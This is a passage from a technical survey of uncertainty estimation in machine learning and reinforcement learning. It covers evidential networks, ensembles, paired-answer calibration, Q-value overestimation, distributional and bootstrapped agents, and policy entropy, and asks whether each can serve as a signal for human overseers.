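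$$Q(\theta) \propto \exp\bigl(-(\theta-f)^2/\lambda\bigr).$$

The network's reported uncertainty does not depend on the number of tosses. With λ = 0.02 and a fair coin, its output amounts to "50%, give or take 10 points" after ten tosses and after ten million. Whoever sets λ therefore decides how ignorant the network appears. Bengs and colleagues prove that a large λ leaves uncertainty that never disappears and that a small λ leaves none, though they acknowledge that their two theorems may not cover every value in between.

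Their simulations measure the spread of Q on a scale from 0, for a single point, to 9.97, for the uniform distribution. After ten tosses of a fair coin, the spread was 0 with λ = 0.00001 and 9.6 with λ = 1. After 100,000 tosses, it had shrunk to 3.2 with λ = 1 and 4.9 with λ = 10. These figures are consistent with a penalty applied once to the whole sample instead of once per toss, which amounts to reducing λ as data accumulate. A Bayesian prior works much the same way. But as the paper points out, someone outside the learner still controls how much uncertainty it shows.

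### Why a better loss does not help

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, ask whether some other loss could reward honest second-order predictions. A short calculation shows why single outcomes are not enough. Suppose the learner's actual belief is Q and it outputs R. Its expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim Q}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\theta}\bigl[L(R,y)\bigr] = \sum_y \bar\theta(y)\,L(R,y),$$

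where θ̄ is the mean of Q. Nothing else about Q enters. Certainty that a coin is fair has the same mean as an even split between a two-headed coin and a two-tailed one, so any output R has the same expected loss under both beliefs. If a loss made the honest output uniquely best for the fair coin, it would make that same output best for the mystery coin, where it would be false. No strictly proper scoring rule for second-order predictions can therefore exist as long as each prediction meets only one outcome.

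The paper states a stronger theorem, that under certain conditions no loss is even proper. The theorem covers losses that fall exactly when Q's average probability for the observed outcome rises, and losses that penalise sharp peaks heavily. The paper notes that these two cases don't include every possible loss. The result for the first case also appears too strong. For two outcomes, the squared error of Q's mean meets the conditions and is proper, since no output does better than the honest one. But every other output with the same mean does equally well, so this loss still gives the model no reason to output the right spread.

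These results don't rule out Bayesian methods, though the prior influences their answers. Evidential networks can still be useful for other purposes. Shen and Wornell (2024) find in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* that the epistemic uncertainty these networks report does not vanish even with infinite data, and that the networks make more sense as detectors of out-of-distribution inputs. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* that the reported uncertainty is relative, not absolute. An overseer could test whether the signal ranks risky inputs above safe ones and set a threshold based on the results, but shouldn't read it as a measure of how much the model doesn't know.

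### Disagreement between several networks

Deep ensembles produce a spread without requiring any single network to output one. An engineer trains M networks on the same data, giving each one different random starting weights and usually a different order of examples. Each network m then outputs its own probabilities p_m for a new input, and their average p̄ is the ensemble's prediction. The entropy decomposition from the first section becomes

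$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \mathrm{KL}(p_m\,\|\,\bar p).$$

As before, the first term on the right represents aleatoric uncertainty and the second represents epistemic uncertainty. The second term, the mutual information, now measures how much the members differ from their average.

Here are two ensembles of two networks, both of which predict 50% for heads:

| Members' probabilities of heads | Total entropy | Mean member entropy | Disagreement |
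|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |

Researchers hope that plentiful data will make an ensemble's members agree, and that their different random starting points will keep them apart where data is scarce. The impossibility results don't apply, because each member learns only an ordinary probability with an ordinary loss. But for the same reason, nothing in training ensures that the disagreement is the right size. Engineers also use ensembles in reinforcement learning, with value networks, policies, world models or reward models as members.

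Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network. Dropout switches off random units during training, and this method keeps doing so at test time, runs the same input several times and measures how much the outputs vary. Distance-aware methods measure how far an input's internal representation lies from those of the training data, for instance from the centre of each class. They take little compute, often a single pass, but distance reflects how unfamiliar an input is more than how likely the model is to be wrong.

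Hoarau compared these approaches by checking whether the variance between members equals their average squared error around the observed frequency. On CIFAR-10, dropout and a closely related method did fairly well. On a simple artificial dataset, a method based on distance from class centres showed high uncertainty in the far corners, although the errors were not concentrated there. Even a perfect result on this test cannot distinguish fair coins from an even mix of two-headed and two-tailed ones. If the members output 0.9 and 0.1 and half the tosses land on heads, the variance and the squared error are both 0.16 in either case.

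### What ensembles miss

An ensemble's members can all make the same mistake, and then their agreement is misleading. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2026), in *Position: Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Methods Are Fundamentally Incomplete*, demonstrate this with a curve that oscillates rapidly with almost no noise on the left and is smooth but noisy on the right. The members of a deep ensemble failed to follow the oscillations, made similar errors, and treated the misfit as noise. The ensemble therefore gave high aleatoric and low epistemic uncertainty on the left, where more knowledge would have helped.

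The members also share a dataset, so their disagreement reflects random differences in training but not the effect of sampling different data. To measure both effects, the researchers drew 20 datasets and trained ten networks on each. The ordinary ten-member ensemble underestimated the resulting variance, as did ensembles whose members train on resampled versions of the data. The paper recommends treating such estimates as lower bounds and testing for shared errors separately on held-out data. An overseer therefore has reason to stop the system when the members disagree, but needs more than their agreement to let it continue.

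*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) measures how this problem changes with scale. It divides the ensemble members' average excess loss, meaning their loss above the lowest that any model could reach, into two parts. The visible part shows up as disagreement between members and disappears when their predictions are pooled. The invisible part remains after pooling and includes the errors that all members share. Across several public model families, a tenfold increase in parameters reduced the visible part by roughly 24% to 37% and the invisible part by roughly 42% to 53%, according to the fitted curves. Larger models therefore disagree less, but their disagreement accounts for a larger share of their excess loss. The size of this share is uncertain because nobody knows the lowest possible loss exactly.

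In the larger public models, disagreement also predicted a model's excess loss in a given context, as estimated from a stronger reference model, better than entropy or a linear probe did. This supports using ensembles, even if they miss part of the error.

### What ensembles cost for language models

An ensemble of five language models normally requires five pretraining runs and five forward passes for every token. *Uncertainty-Aware Gradient Signal-to-Noise Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes full ensembles as impractical even for standard fine-tuning. The usual way to reduce the compute is a LoRA ensemble, whose members share one frozen model and differ only in their added weights. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) uses a LoRA ensemble to calculate the entropy decomposition for each token.

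Sharing most of the training also removes most of the disagreement. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained small character-level models that shared the beginning of a run and then continued with the data in different orders. If b/T is the shared fraction of training, the share of disagreement lost is approximately

$$0.857\,(b/T)^{0.445}.$$

Models that separate halfway through training lose about 63% of the disagreement found between fully independent models. If they separate with a tenth of the run left, the formula predicts a loss of about 82%. Pairs of LoRA members that started from a late checkpoint disagreed two to four times less than fully trained branches from the same checkpoint. A disagreement threshold chosen on independent models would therefore rarely trigger on a LoRA ensemble. The smaller disagreement might still rank inputs well, since AUROC doesn't depend on scale, but an engineer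 would need to measure that separately.

Another option is to distil the large model into several small ones. *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation* (2026) describes a method that needs six passes through small draft models and one through the main model. It reports competitive detection of false statements when models with 1 billion parameters check one with 8 billion. Some systems already keep such draft models in memory to speed up text generation, so the method adds little overhead for them.

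*One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) repeats an older caution that a single larger network may offer the same benefits as an ensemble. In the tests by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, most ensembles had a higher loss than one larger model with the same total budget, although the gap generally narrowed with scale. But a single larger model has no other members whose disagreement could signal uncertainty. An overseer who mainly wants a trigger might do better to compare existing models, as the researchers did with similar-sized Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models. This requires extra passes but no extra training.

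### Two answers to the same question

A single model can learn to measure its own ignorance if the training data contain more than one answer per question. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, explain this with X-rays of injured bones. Suppose a model gives a group of scans a 50% chance of needing a cast. Either every scan is ambiguous, or half clearly need a cast and half clearly don't, and the model cannot tell which are which. With one doctor's opinion per scan, the data are half yes and half no in both situations. With two independent opinions, ambiguous scans give yes-yes, yes-no, no-yes and no-no equally often, while clear scans give only yes-yes and no-no.

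Bengs and colleagues argue that data for second-order learning cannot exist because each input has only one true probability. The paired-answer method avoids this problem by defining ignorance over a group of inputs that the model treats alike. The true probability can vary within the group, and the pairs of answers measure how much it varies.

Johnson and colleagues train a model to predict the first answer from the question, then the second answer from the question and the first answer. The loss is ordinary log loss on the pair. Seeing the first answer helps only if the model did not already know the true probabilities, and the paper calls this use of the first answer "cheating". The size of the improvement gives an estimate of the variance of the true probability around the prediction:

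$$V(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x)\,\bigl[p(y \mid y, x) - p(y \mid x)\bigr],$$

where p(y | y, x) is the probability of y as the second answer when the first was also y. For coins, it works out as follows:

| Coins the model cannot tell apart | First toss heads | Second toss heads, after heads | V | Square root of V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All fair | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Half land heads 90% of the time, half 10% | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.4 |
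| Half two-headed, half two-tailed | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

In each row, the square root of V equals the distance between the prediction of 0.5 and the true probability. Johnson and colleagues prove that a model that is calibrated on pairs always gives the correct mean and variance of the true probabilities within each group. They also derive an error bar, showing that the chance of the prediction being off by √(V/β) or more is at most β. With V = 0.0005, at least 95% of such predictions are therefore within 10 percentage points of the true probability.

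They tested this on CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs that more than 50 people each labelled. The models had to predict what share of people would choose each label. A harder version added classes and scrambled the middle of each image. The table compares each method's average estimate of its squared error with the actual squared error:

| Method | Standard: estimated | Standard: actual | Harder: estimated | Harder: actual |
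|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential network | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Distance-aware network | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| Ordinary network, trained on pairs | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Distance-aware network, trained on pairs | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's error nearly tripled on the harder task, but its estimate of that error did not change. The distance-aware network trained on pairs estimated its own error almost exactly on both tasks and matched the ensemble's accuracy. The other methods were trained on the same two labels as separate examples, so the advantage came from training on the labels jointly, not from having more of them.

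The method also works for text, where a low probability may mean only that there are many ways to phrase an answer. Johnson and colleagues divide an answer's probability, p(y | x), by its probability after the model is shown that same answer as a first response, p(y | y, x). If an unusual but correct phrasing has a probability of 2% both times, the ratio is 1. If a doubtful claim rises from 10% to 40%, the ratio is 0.25. For a calibrated model, the share of answers that the true source would never give is at most one minus the average ratio. In a test with a small language model trained on true statements about the digits of π, the share of such answers mostly stayed within this limit. Filtering by the ratio left no more false statements than filtering by probability or by agreement between samples. Miscalibration sometimes pushed the ratio above 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model,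 and malformed answers occasionally gave enormous values.

In another test, a model imitated experts who crossed a frozen lake and always avoided an unsafe patch, which the model could see only half the time. When the patch was hidden, the filter rejected paths that might cross it and kept safe ones, although the training data contained no accidents. Such rejections could be used to stop an agent that copies people who know more than it does.

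Ahdritz and colleagues extend the idea from two answers to k answers. Their standard, higher-order calibration, requires the predicted distribution over probabilities to match the actual distribution among the inputs that receive that prediction. When a model meets this standard, the mean entropy term in the decomposition equals the true average aleatoric uncertainty of those inputs. For yes-or-no questions, two answers are enough if uncertainty is measured with the Brier version of entropy, but the usual entropy needs more.

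The method can also correct a model after training. An engineer collects k answers for each input in a calibration set, groups the inputs by the model's prediction, and records how often each combination of answers occurs in each group. On CIFAR-10H, the estimates of aleatoric uncertainty became more accurate as k grew, and raising k above two clearly helped. In three of the most uncertain groups, the estimates were within 0.01 of the true values.

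The main obstacle is collecting several independent answers for each input. A hospital can ask two doctors about the same scan, and a developer can sample a large model many times to train a smaller one, but a patient's health outcome happens only once. When there are many possible answers, the number of examples needed can also grow very quickly with k, the number of answers per input. The answers must be independent because two doctors who learned the same wrong rule will agree, and the model will learn to be certain of their mistake. The guarantees also hold only for inputs like those in the training or calibration data. Ahdritz and colleagues leave open how to detect out-of-distribution inputs, so an overseer would still need a separate signal for novelty.

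## What do the values in a value-based agent say about its confidence?

Q-learning, the method behind the deep Q-network (DQN), corrects the estimated value of an action each time the agent takes it:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\Bigl[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\Bigr].$$

Here α is the step size. The bracketed expression is the temporal-difference error (TD error), the same gap as in the DQN loss, and its first two terms are the target. If the estimate is 5, the reward is 1, the best value in the next state is 6 and γ is 0.9, the target is 6.4 and the TD error is 1.4. With α = 0.1, the estimate rises to 5.14. DQN makes the same kind of correction by adjusting its weights. It takes the next state's value from a target network, an older copy of itself that it updates periodically.

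If learning succeeds, Q(s,a) is the expected return (the discounted sum of future rewards) when the agent takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. Doubling every reward in a game doubles every Q-value without changing what the agent knows, so no particular Q-value can mean "90% sure".

A partial exception is a task with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, without discounting, where the Q-value estimates the probability of success. Even then, it doesn't measure whether the action is the right one. In a lost position, for example, an agent may correctly give every move a value of 0 and have nothing left to learn about the position.

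The gap between the values of the best action and the runner-up measures how much the choice matters rather than how confident the agent is. If two roads take the same time to get home, the gap is zero even for an agent that has driven both a thousand times. A large gap may just be the result of an error in one of the estimates.

### The bias from taking a maximum

Q-learning also makes some of its values too high. The update uses the largest of several estimates, and the largest estimate is often the one with the most flattering error. van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, work through a case in which all m actions have the same true value and each estimate has a random error between −1 and 1. On average, the maximum is too high by

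$$\frac{m-1}{m+1},$$

which is 0.33 for two actions and 0.82 for ten. With two actions, the estimates also differ by 0.67 on average, although the choice makes no difference at all.

Errors that don't come from noise can also inflate the maximum. Van Hasselt and colleagues consider a state with m actions whose true values are all equal. They prove that if the errors in the estimated values average zero across the actions and have a mean square of C, the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m−1)). This inflated maximum then enters the target for the previous state, so the error spreads backwards.

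They also fitted curves to the values of ten equally good actions, using exact values at a limited set of states. A curve flexible enough to pass through every training point had larger errors away from those points, so the highest of the ten estimates was further from the true value. A high value can therefore result from a state being unfamiliar, which is the opposite of what an overseer would want from a confidence signal.

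On Atari games, DQN's estimates ended up consistently above the returns its best policies earned. In two games the overestimation was extreme, and scores dropped when it began. The paper calls this "overoptimism in the face of apparent certainty". Its remedy, Double DQN, picks the next action with the current network and takes that action's value from the target network. This brought the estimates much closer to the real returns. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes the remedy as partial. The target network is an older copy of the network that picks the action, so the two are likely to share some errors. Even an unbiased Q-value would still be only an average return.

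### Learning the spread of returns

Distributional reinforcement learning replaces the average with a whole distribution. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, train a network to predict the random return Z, using

$$Z(s,a) \overset{D}{=} R + \gamma Z(S',A'),$$

where the symbol in the middle means that both sides have the same distribution. Their algorithm, C51, fixes 51 possible returns at equal intervals and learns a probability for each.

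QR-DQN does the reverse. In *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017) fix the probabilities at 1/N each and have the network learn the N returns. Each output learns one quantile through an asymmetric loss. For the 90% quantile, the loss per unit of error is 0.9 when the prediction is too low and 0.1 when it is too high. The average loss is lowest at the value that 90% of returns fall below.

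Either network predicts a spread of returns, which can be much larger than the agent's uncertainty about an action's value. If an action gives a reward of 0 or 2 with equal probability and then ends the game, the standard deviation of the return is still 1 after 10,000 tries, because the rewards vary that much. The standard error of the mean is 1/√10,000, or 0.01, so the spread of predicted returns is a hundred times larger than the uncertainty about the action's value.

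A small spread can also be mistaken for confidence. After a single try that gave a reward of 2, a network that fits its data will probably put all its quantiles at 2, so the spread will be zero even though the agent has seen almost nothing.

QR-DQN is trained to approximate the spread of returns, and Dabney and colleagues state outright that its distribution is not meant to capture uncertainty in the value estimate. For a fixed policy, they prove that each full round of the idealised update shrinks the largest remaining error in the distributions by at least the factor γ, so the distributions converge to the network's best approximation of the real spread. More data makes that approximation more accurate without making it narrower. When the policy is also changing, convergence is less certain, and Bellemare and colleagues found that the distributions can be unstable.

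An overseer can still use the spread as a measure of risk, and could send actions with a small chance of a terrible outcome for review, although the reviewer should not expect further experience to remove that chance. Some recent value networks also output a histogram without learning the distribution of returns. *Stop Regressing*, a 2024 paper on training values by classification, describes two such designs, in which the engineer builds the target histogram around a single expected return. The paper treats C51, which does learn the distribution, as a separate option. An overseer should therefore check how a network learned its histogram before interpreting the width.

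### When ignorance leaks into the spread

The spread of the quantiles measures noise on familiar inputs, but the quantiles haven't been trained on unfamiliar ones and may take almost any value there. Clements, Van Delft and colleagues (2020) point out in *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the variance of the quantiles then reflects both noise and the agent's ignorance.

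Their solution uses two networks, A and B, that fit the same targets but are drawn separately from the range of plausible fits. With q for a quantile's predicted value, the two estimates are

$$\text{ignorance} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_i\bigl[(q_i^A - q_i^B)^2\bigr], \qquad \text{noise} = \mathrm{cov}_i\bigl(q_i^A, q_i^B\bigr).$$

Here is how they work with two quantiles per network:

| Action | Quantiles of A | Quantiles of B | Variance of A alone | Noise estimate | Ignorance estimate |
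|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, pays 0 or 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar | 0, 6 | 2, 4 | 9 | 3 | 2 |

The split has the same form as the entropy decomposition, but uses variance instead of entropy. Both estimates are correct on average, but a single estimate can be far off with only two networks.

Clements and colleagues tested the difference on a small grid beside a cliff. The path along the ledge had an expected return of 4.8, but the wind there had a 5% chance of knocking the agent off. The safe path always returned 4. Two cautious agents penalised noisy actions, one using the plain variance of the quantiles and the other their covariance. Both learned to take the safe path, but the agent using plain variance overestimated the noise, took longer to find that path and fell more often. The result supports separating the two quantities, but it concerns safe learning and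 does not test whether the ignorance estimate detects errors after training. That estimate also covers only the next target, not everything the agent doesn't know about later steps.

### Several estimates of the same value

Ignorance about later steps is a problem specific to reinforcement learning. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) gives an example in which state 1 always leads to state 2 without any reward. Without discounting, the value of state 1 is as uncertain as the value of state 2. But if a network outputs a mean and a spread for state 1, training both with squared error on independent samples of state 2's value drives the spread to zero. The same collapse occurs in evidential networks without a penalty.

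Bootstrapped DQN avoids the collapse by carrying several complete value estimates side by side. Osband, Blundell and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN*, built it as follows:

1. The network's lower layers are common to all estimates. Above them it divides into K = 10 heads, each with its own random starting weights and its own set of Q-values.
2. At the start of each episode, the agent picks a head at random and follows that head's best actions until the episode ends.
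3. The agent stores each experience with K flags, which determine the heads that will train on it.
4. Each head learns from a target that uses its own older copy. If the heads disagree about state 2, they therefore go on to disagree about state 1.

The ten heads were meant to encourage exploration, because an agent following a head that happens to overrate an untried action will try it. Across 49 Atari games, the agent reached human performance about 30% faster than DQN, though it ran about 20% slower on a single machine. An overseer can also use the variance between the heads as a signal of ignorance. For the action that gives a reward of 0 or 2, all ten heads should approach a value of 1, and the variance between them should approach zero.

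The flags had little effect on Atari, where performance was similar however much data the heads shared. The final version therefore trained every head on all the data. The heads then differed mainly because of their random starting weights, and the paper warns that this will not be enough in every situation.

The later paper on randomised priors shows how disagreement between heads can fail as a measure of uncertainty. Suppose the agent has not yet found any reward. Every target is then zero plus the discounted value of the next state, so a head can match all of them by predicting zero. The simplest function that does this is zero everywhere. All ten heads may learn it, and they would then agree even about states the agent has never visited, where its uncertainty should be highest.

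The remedy gives each head k a second network p_k with random weights that training never changes. The head's value is the sum of the two:

$$Q_k(s,a) = f_k(s,a) + p_k(s,a).$$

If the fixed parts of two heads output 0.8 and −0.5 in a visited state whose true value is zero, training pushes their learned parts to −0.8 and 0.5, so both heads correctly predict zero. In an unvisited state, the fixed parts output other arbitrary numbers that the learned parts have not been trained to cancel, so the heads disagree until the agent visits. For linear models with Gaussian noise, Osband and colleagues prove that this procedure, with suitable noise added to the data, draws exact samples from the Bayesian posterior. Deep networks have no such guarantee, and the engineer's choice of fixed networks affects the size of the disagreement.

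In *Exploration via Epistemic Value Estimation*, Schmitt, Shawe-Taylor and van Hasselt (2023) estimate uncertainty with a single network instead of an ensemble. They use the network's gradients to estimate a plausible range for each weight given the data, then draw random weights within that range and measure how much the values change. The method matched bootstrapped DQN on a standard exploration task and needs one extra gradient pass. They also write that the field has reached no consensus on how to measure uncertainty about values.

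### Can value uncertainty detect a new situation?

Most of this work judges uncertainty by how fast an agent learns, but a few experiments test it as a novelty signal. In *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2019) trained agents on a 12 × 4 grid with the start always in the left half and the goal always in the right, then tested them with the sides swapped. With ten bootstrap heads, uncertainty fell during training but was always higher on the swapped grid, and adding fixed prior networks widened the difference. With Monte Carlo dropout, uncertainty was sometimes higher on the original grid during training, so no threshold would have reliably separated the two. One likely reason is that dropout's spread doesn't shrink as data accumulates. Osband and colleagues prove that it stays the same when every example in the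 data is repeated many times. However, a version that learns its own dropout rates did no better.

The follow-up, *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues, 2020), added an actual trigger. It raised an alarm whenever uncertainty was more than one standard deviation above its average on the training data. The changes now came in steps. On the grid, the start and goal areas moved one column at a time, and in LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the landing pad moved gradually from the upper left to the lower right. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of new states that the alarm catches, and 1 is perfect:

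| Signal | F1 on the grid | F1 in LunarLander |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between bootstrap heads | 0.674 to 0.958 | up to 0.903 |
| Dropout | 0.020 to 0.738 | 0.280 to 0.484 |

The heads did best on the largest changes. The 0.674 came from the smallest change on the grid and is only slightly above the 0.667 that an alarm that always fired would score if new and familiar states were equally common. If the uncertainties followed a bell curve, the threshold would also flag about 16% of familiar states, which is far too many for a human supervisor to check in a long-running system.

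Disagreement between the heads also rose as the agent's return fell across versions of the task. This is encouraging because an overseer cares more about failure than about novelty itself. But these results are averages over whole versions of a task, so they don't show that disagreement identifies individual bad decisions. Both tasks were also deterministic, so the tests didn't measure how well the heads would work with noise.

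Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022) judged ensembles much less favourably in *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*. They added four methods of estimating uncertainty to DQN: dropout, an ensemble of 80 networks, deep kernel learning and an evidential network called PostNet. Deep kernel learning measures how close a state's internal representation is to a set of learned reference points. PostNet's density estimator measures how common such representations were in training. The tasks were LunarLander, balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole) and swinging up a two-part arm (Acrobot). At test time, they replaced the state with random noise at every step and compared epistemic uncertainty on the real states and the noise.

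Deep kernel learning and PostNet had very high AUROC values, while dropout and the ensemble did poorly. Using 80 networks instead of 10 made little difference. PostNet was the only method whose uncertainty fell during training.

This was an easy test because many of the fake states were impossible. A CartPole episode ends when the pole leans more than 15 degrees (0.26 radians), and the noise had a standard deviation of 1, so about four in five of the fake states had a pole angle that cannot occur during an episode. A simple range check would have caught them. An ensemble that misses such states is not a safe novelty detector on its own.

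The two groups may disagree because they used different tests and different ensembles. Sedlmeier and colleagues rearranged familiar objects and used ten heads on shared layers. Charpentier and colleagues used states with no structure and 80 separate networks without fixed priors. The missing priors can't fully explain the disagreement, because bootstrap heads without them also worked on the grid. Nobody appears to have run both ensembles on both kinds of change.

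The two best methods in the second study measure distance or density, so they resemble a separate novelty detector attached to a DQN agent. Charpentier and colleagues found that both also gave higher uncertainty when the states were distorted more strongly. Disturbing the agent's actions was the hardest case, and none of the four methods has a guarantee for it.

### What the replay buffer adds

DQN and related algorithms store past experiences in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it. The buffer includes states that earlier versions of the policy reached, many of them through random exploration, so the network keeps training on a wider range of states than its current policy visits. A state just off the current policy's route is therefore less likely to be new to the network, and the uncertainty signal there is based on some data. This lasts only as long as the experiences stay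 in the buffer, which held the latest 1,000 in the CartPole experiments above.

The buffer also reduces the resources needed to train an ensemble. Q-learning can learn from experience produced by any policy, so all ten heads can train on one stream, and the flags that separate their data add only a few bits per entry. An engineer can also use the stored states to set an alarm threshold.

A popular variant, prioritised replay, samples experiences with a large TD error more often. The TD error measures how surprising an outcome was, which makes it a built-in signal of sorts, but noisy outcomes remain surprising however much the agent has learned. Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* with five actions whose rewards all average 2 but are increasingly noisy. Replay based on the TD error kept sampling the noisiest actions, where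 the agent could learn least from each sample.

Their alternative combines ten bootstrap heads with QR-DQN, so it estimates noise and ignorance separately. It gives each experience the priority

$$p = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\left(1 + \frac{\delta^2 + \hat{E}}{\hat{A}}\right),$$

where Ê is the disagreement between heads, Â is the noise estimate, and δ is the distance between the target and the heads' average prediction. The δ² term is there because heads can agree and still be wrong. In the extreme case, heads that start with identical weights and train on the same data never disagree about anything.

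The δ² term has a drawback for an overseer. When an action gives a reward of 0 or 2 and the heads correctly predict 1, every reward is 1 away from the prediction. δ² so stays at 1 even after 10,000 tries, although the paper counts it as epistemic. Dividing by the noise fixes this for replay. An action with rewards of 0 or 2 and one with rewards of 0 or 20 both end up with a priority of about 0.35, whereas their TD errors are 1 and 10. But the priority never falls to zero for a noisy action, and it is available only after the agent has acted. A trigger that must stop an action in advance has to rely on Ê, which misses errors that all heads share.

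On 57 Atari games, the new priority gave a higher median score than the same ensemble with priorities based on the TD error, so the gain did not come from the ensemble alone. In a timing test on Pong, adding the ensemble to QR-DQN increased the time per iteration by about 12% on a GPU and 60% on a CPU, so computing disagreement between value heads is practical for agents of this size. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues measured how well the agents learned, but not whether the disagreement predicts a trained agent's mistakes.

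## Does a policy's entropy show that the agent is unsure?

Policy entropy measures how evenly a policy-gradient agent spreads probability over its possible actions. With two actions, it is 0 bits if the agent always picks the same one and 1 bit if it picks each half the time. Some researchers treat low entropy as confidence. *Reducing Reward Dependence in RL Through Adaptive Confidence Discounting* (2025), for example, calculates an agent's confidence partly as one minus the entropy of its policy. Whether low entropy is a good measure of confidence depends on how training for reward changes the probabilities.

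### Where reward leaves the probabilities

Take again the inputs whose label is "yes" 60% of the time. The agent now answers "yes" or "no" and receives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A softmax policy with two actions can use a single adjustable number, the logit z, which is the difference between the two actions' scores. The probability of "yes" is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

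The agent samples an answer, and the update moves z by the reward times the slope of that answer's log-probability. This slope is 1 − p for "yes" and −p for "no". Since "yes" earns 0.6 on average and "no" earns 0.4, the average update is

$$p \cdot 0.6\,(1-p) \;-\; (1-p)\cdot 0.4\,p \;=\; 0.2\,p(1-p).$$

This is the gradient of the expected reward, 0.4 + 0.2p, with respect to z. It is positive for every p between 0 and 1, so training drives p towards 1, whereas log loss would stop it at 0.6. Always answering "yes" maximizes expected reward because it is right 60% of the time, compared with 52% for a policy that answers "yes" with probability 0.6.

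The updates shrink as p rises. Starting from 50% with a step size of 1, p reaches 60% after about 8 average updates, 90% after about 66 and 99% after about 540. In such a policy, a probability of 90% reflects how long training lasted rather than how often "yes" is right.

### What an entropy bonus adds

Engineers often add a bonus for entropy so that the agent keeps trying alternatives. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes this bonus for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. The bonus penalises a policy that concentrates on a few actions, which reduces the risk of settling too early on a poor solution. If b is the weight of the bonus, the objective in the example becomes

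$$J = 0.4 + 0.2p + b\,H(p), \qquad H(p) = -p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

The slope of H with respect to p is −logit(p), which is −z, so

$$\frac{dJ}{dz} = p(1-p)\,(0.2 - b z).$$

Training now settles where logit(p) = 0.2/b:

| Weight b | Probability of "yes" | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | almost 1 | almost 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| 0.2 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.97 |

The label is "yes" 60% of the time in every row. The last row matches that frequency only by coincidence. Doubling all rewards while keeping b at 0.1 would raise p from 0.88 to 0.98, even though the agent would know no more about the labels. The entropy therefore depends on the weight of the bonus and the scale of the rewards as well as on the gap between the two actions.

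An overseer who knows b can undo the effect in this example. Multiplying 0.1 by logit(0.88) recovers the reward gap of 0.2, and hence the 60%. But this requires training to have finished, and in a longer task it would at best recover a gap in expected return, which, as with Q-values, measures how much the choice matters.

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning goes further and makes entropy part of the agent's objective over a whole episode. Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, equate it with probability matching, in which people and animals choose at random in proportion to expected utility. Choosing this way does not maximise expected utility. In the example, a bonus with b = 0.1 reduces the expected reward from 0.6 to 0.576. They prove that the approach is still optimal for certain tasks in which the reward function varies. Randomness can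 be a sensible hedge in such tasks, but the amount of randomness still doesn't measure how much the agent has learned.

### High entropy without doubt

When two roads home are equally fast, the reward gap is zero, as the gap between Q-values was, and even a small entropy bonus moves the policy to fifty-fifty. The entropy is then at its maximum, no matter how well the agent knows both roads. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) similarly notes that, for agents built on language models, a high-entropy step can be safe and a low-entropy step can be confidently wrong. It adds that summing the entropies of all the steps does not estimate whether the whole attempt will succeed.

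A policy can also have low entropy in states the agent knows little about. Training adjusts the policy only in states the agent visits. Elsewhere, the action probabilities depend on how the network generalises, so an agent that has learned to run right almost everywhere will probably run right in an unfamiliar place too.

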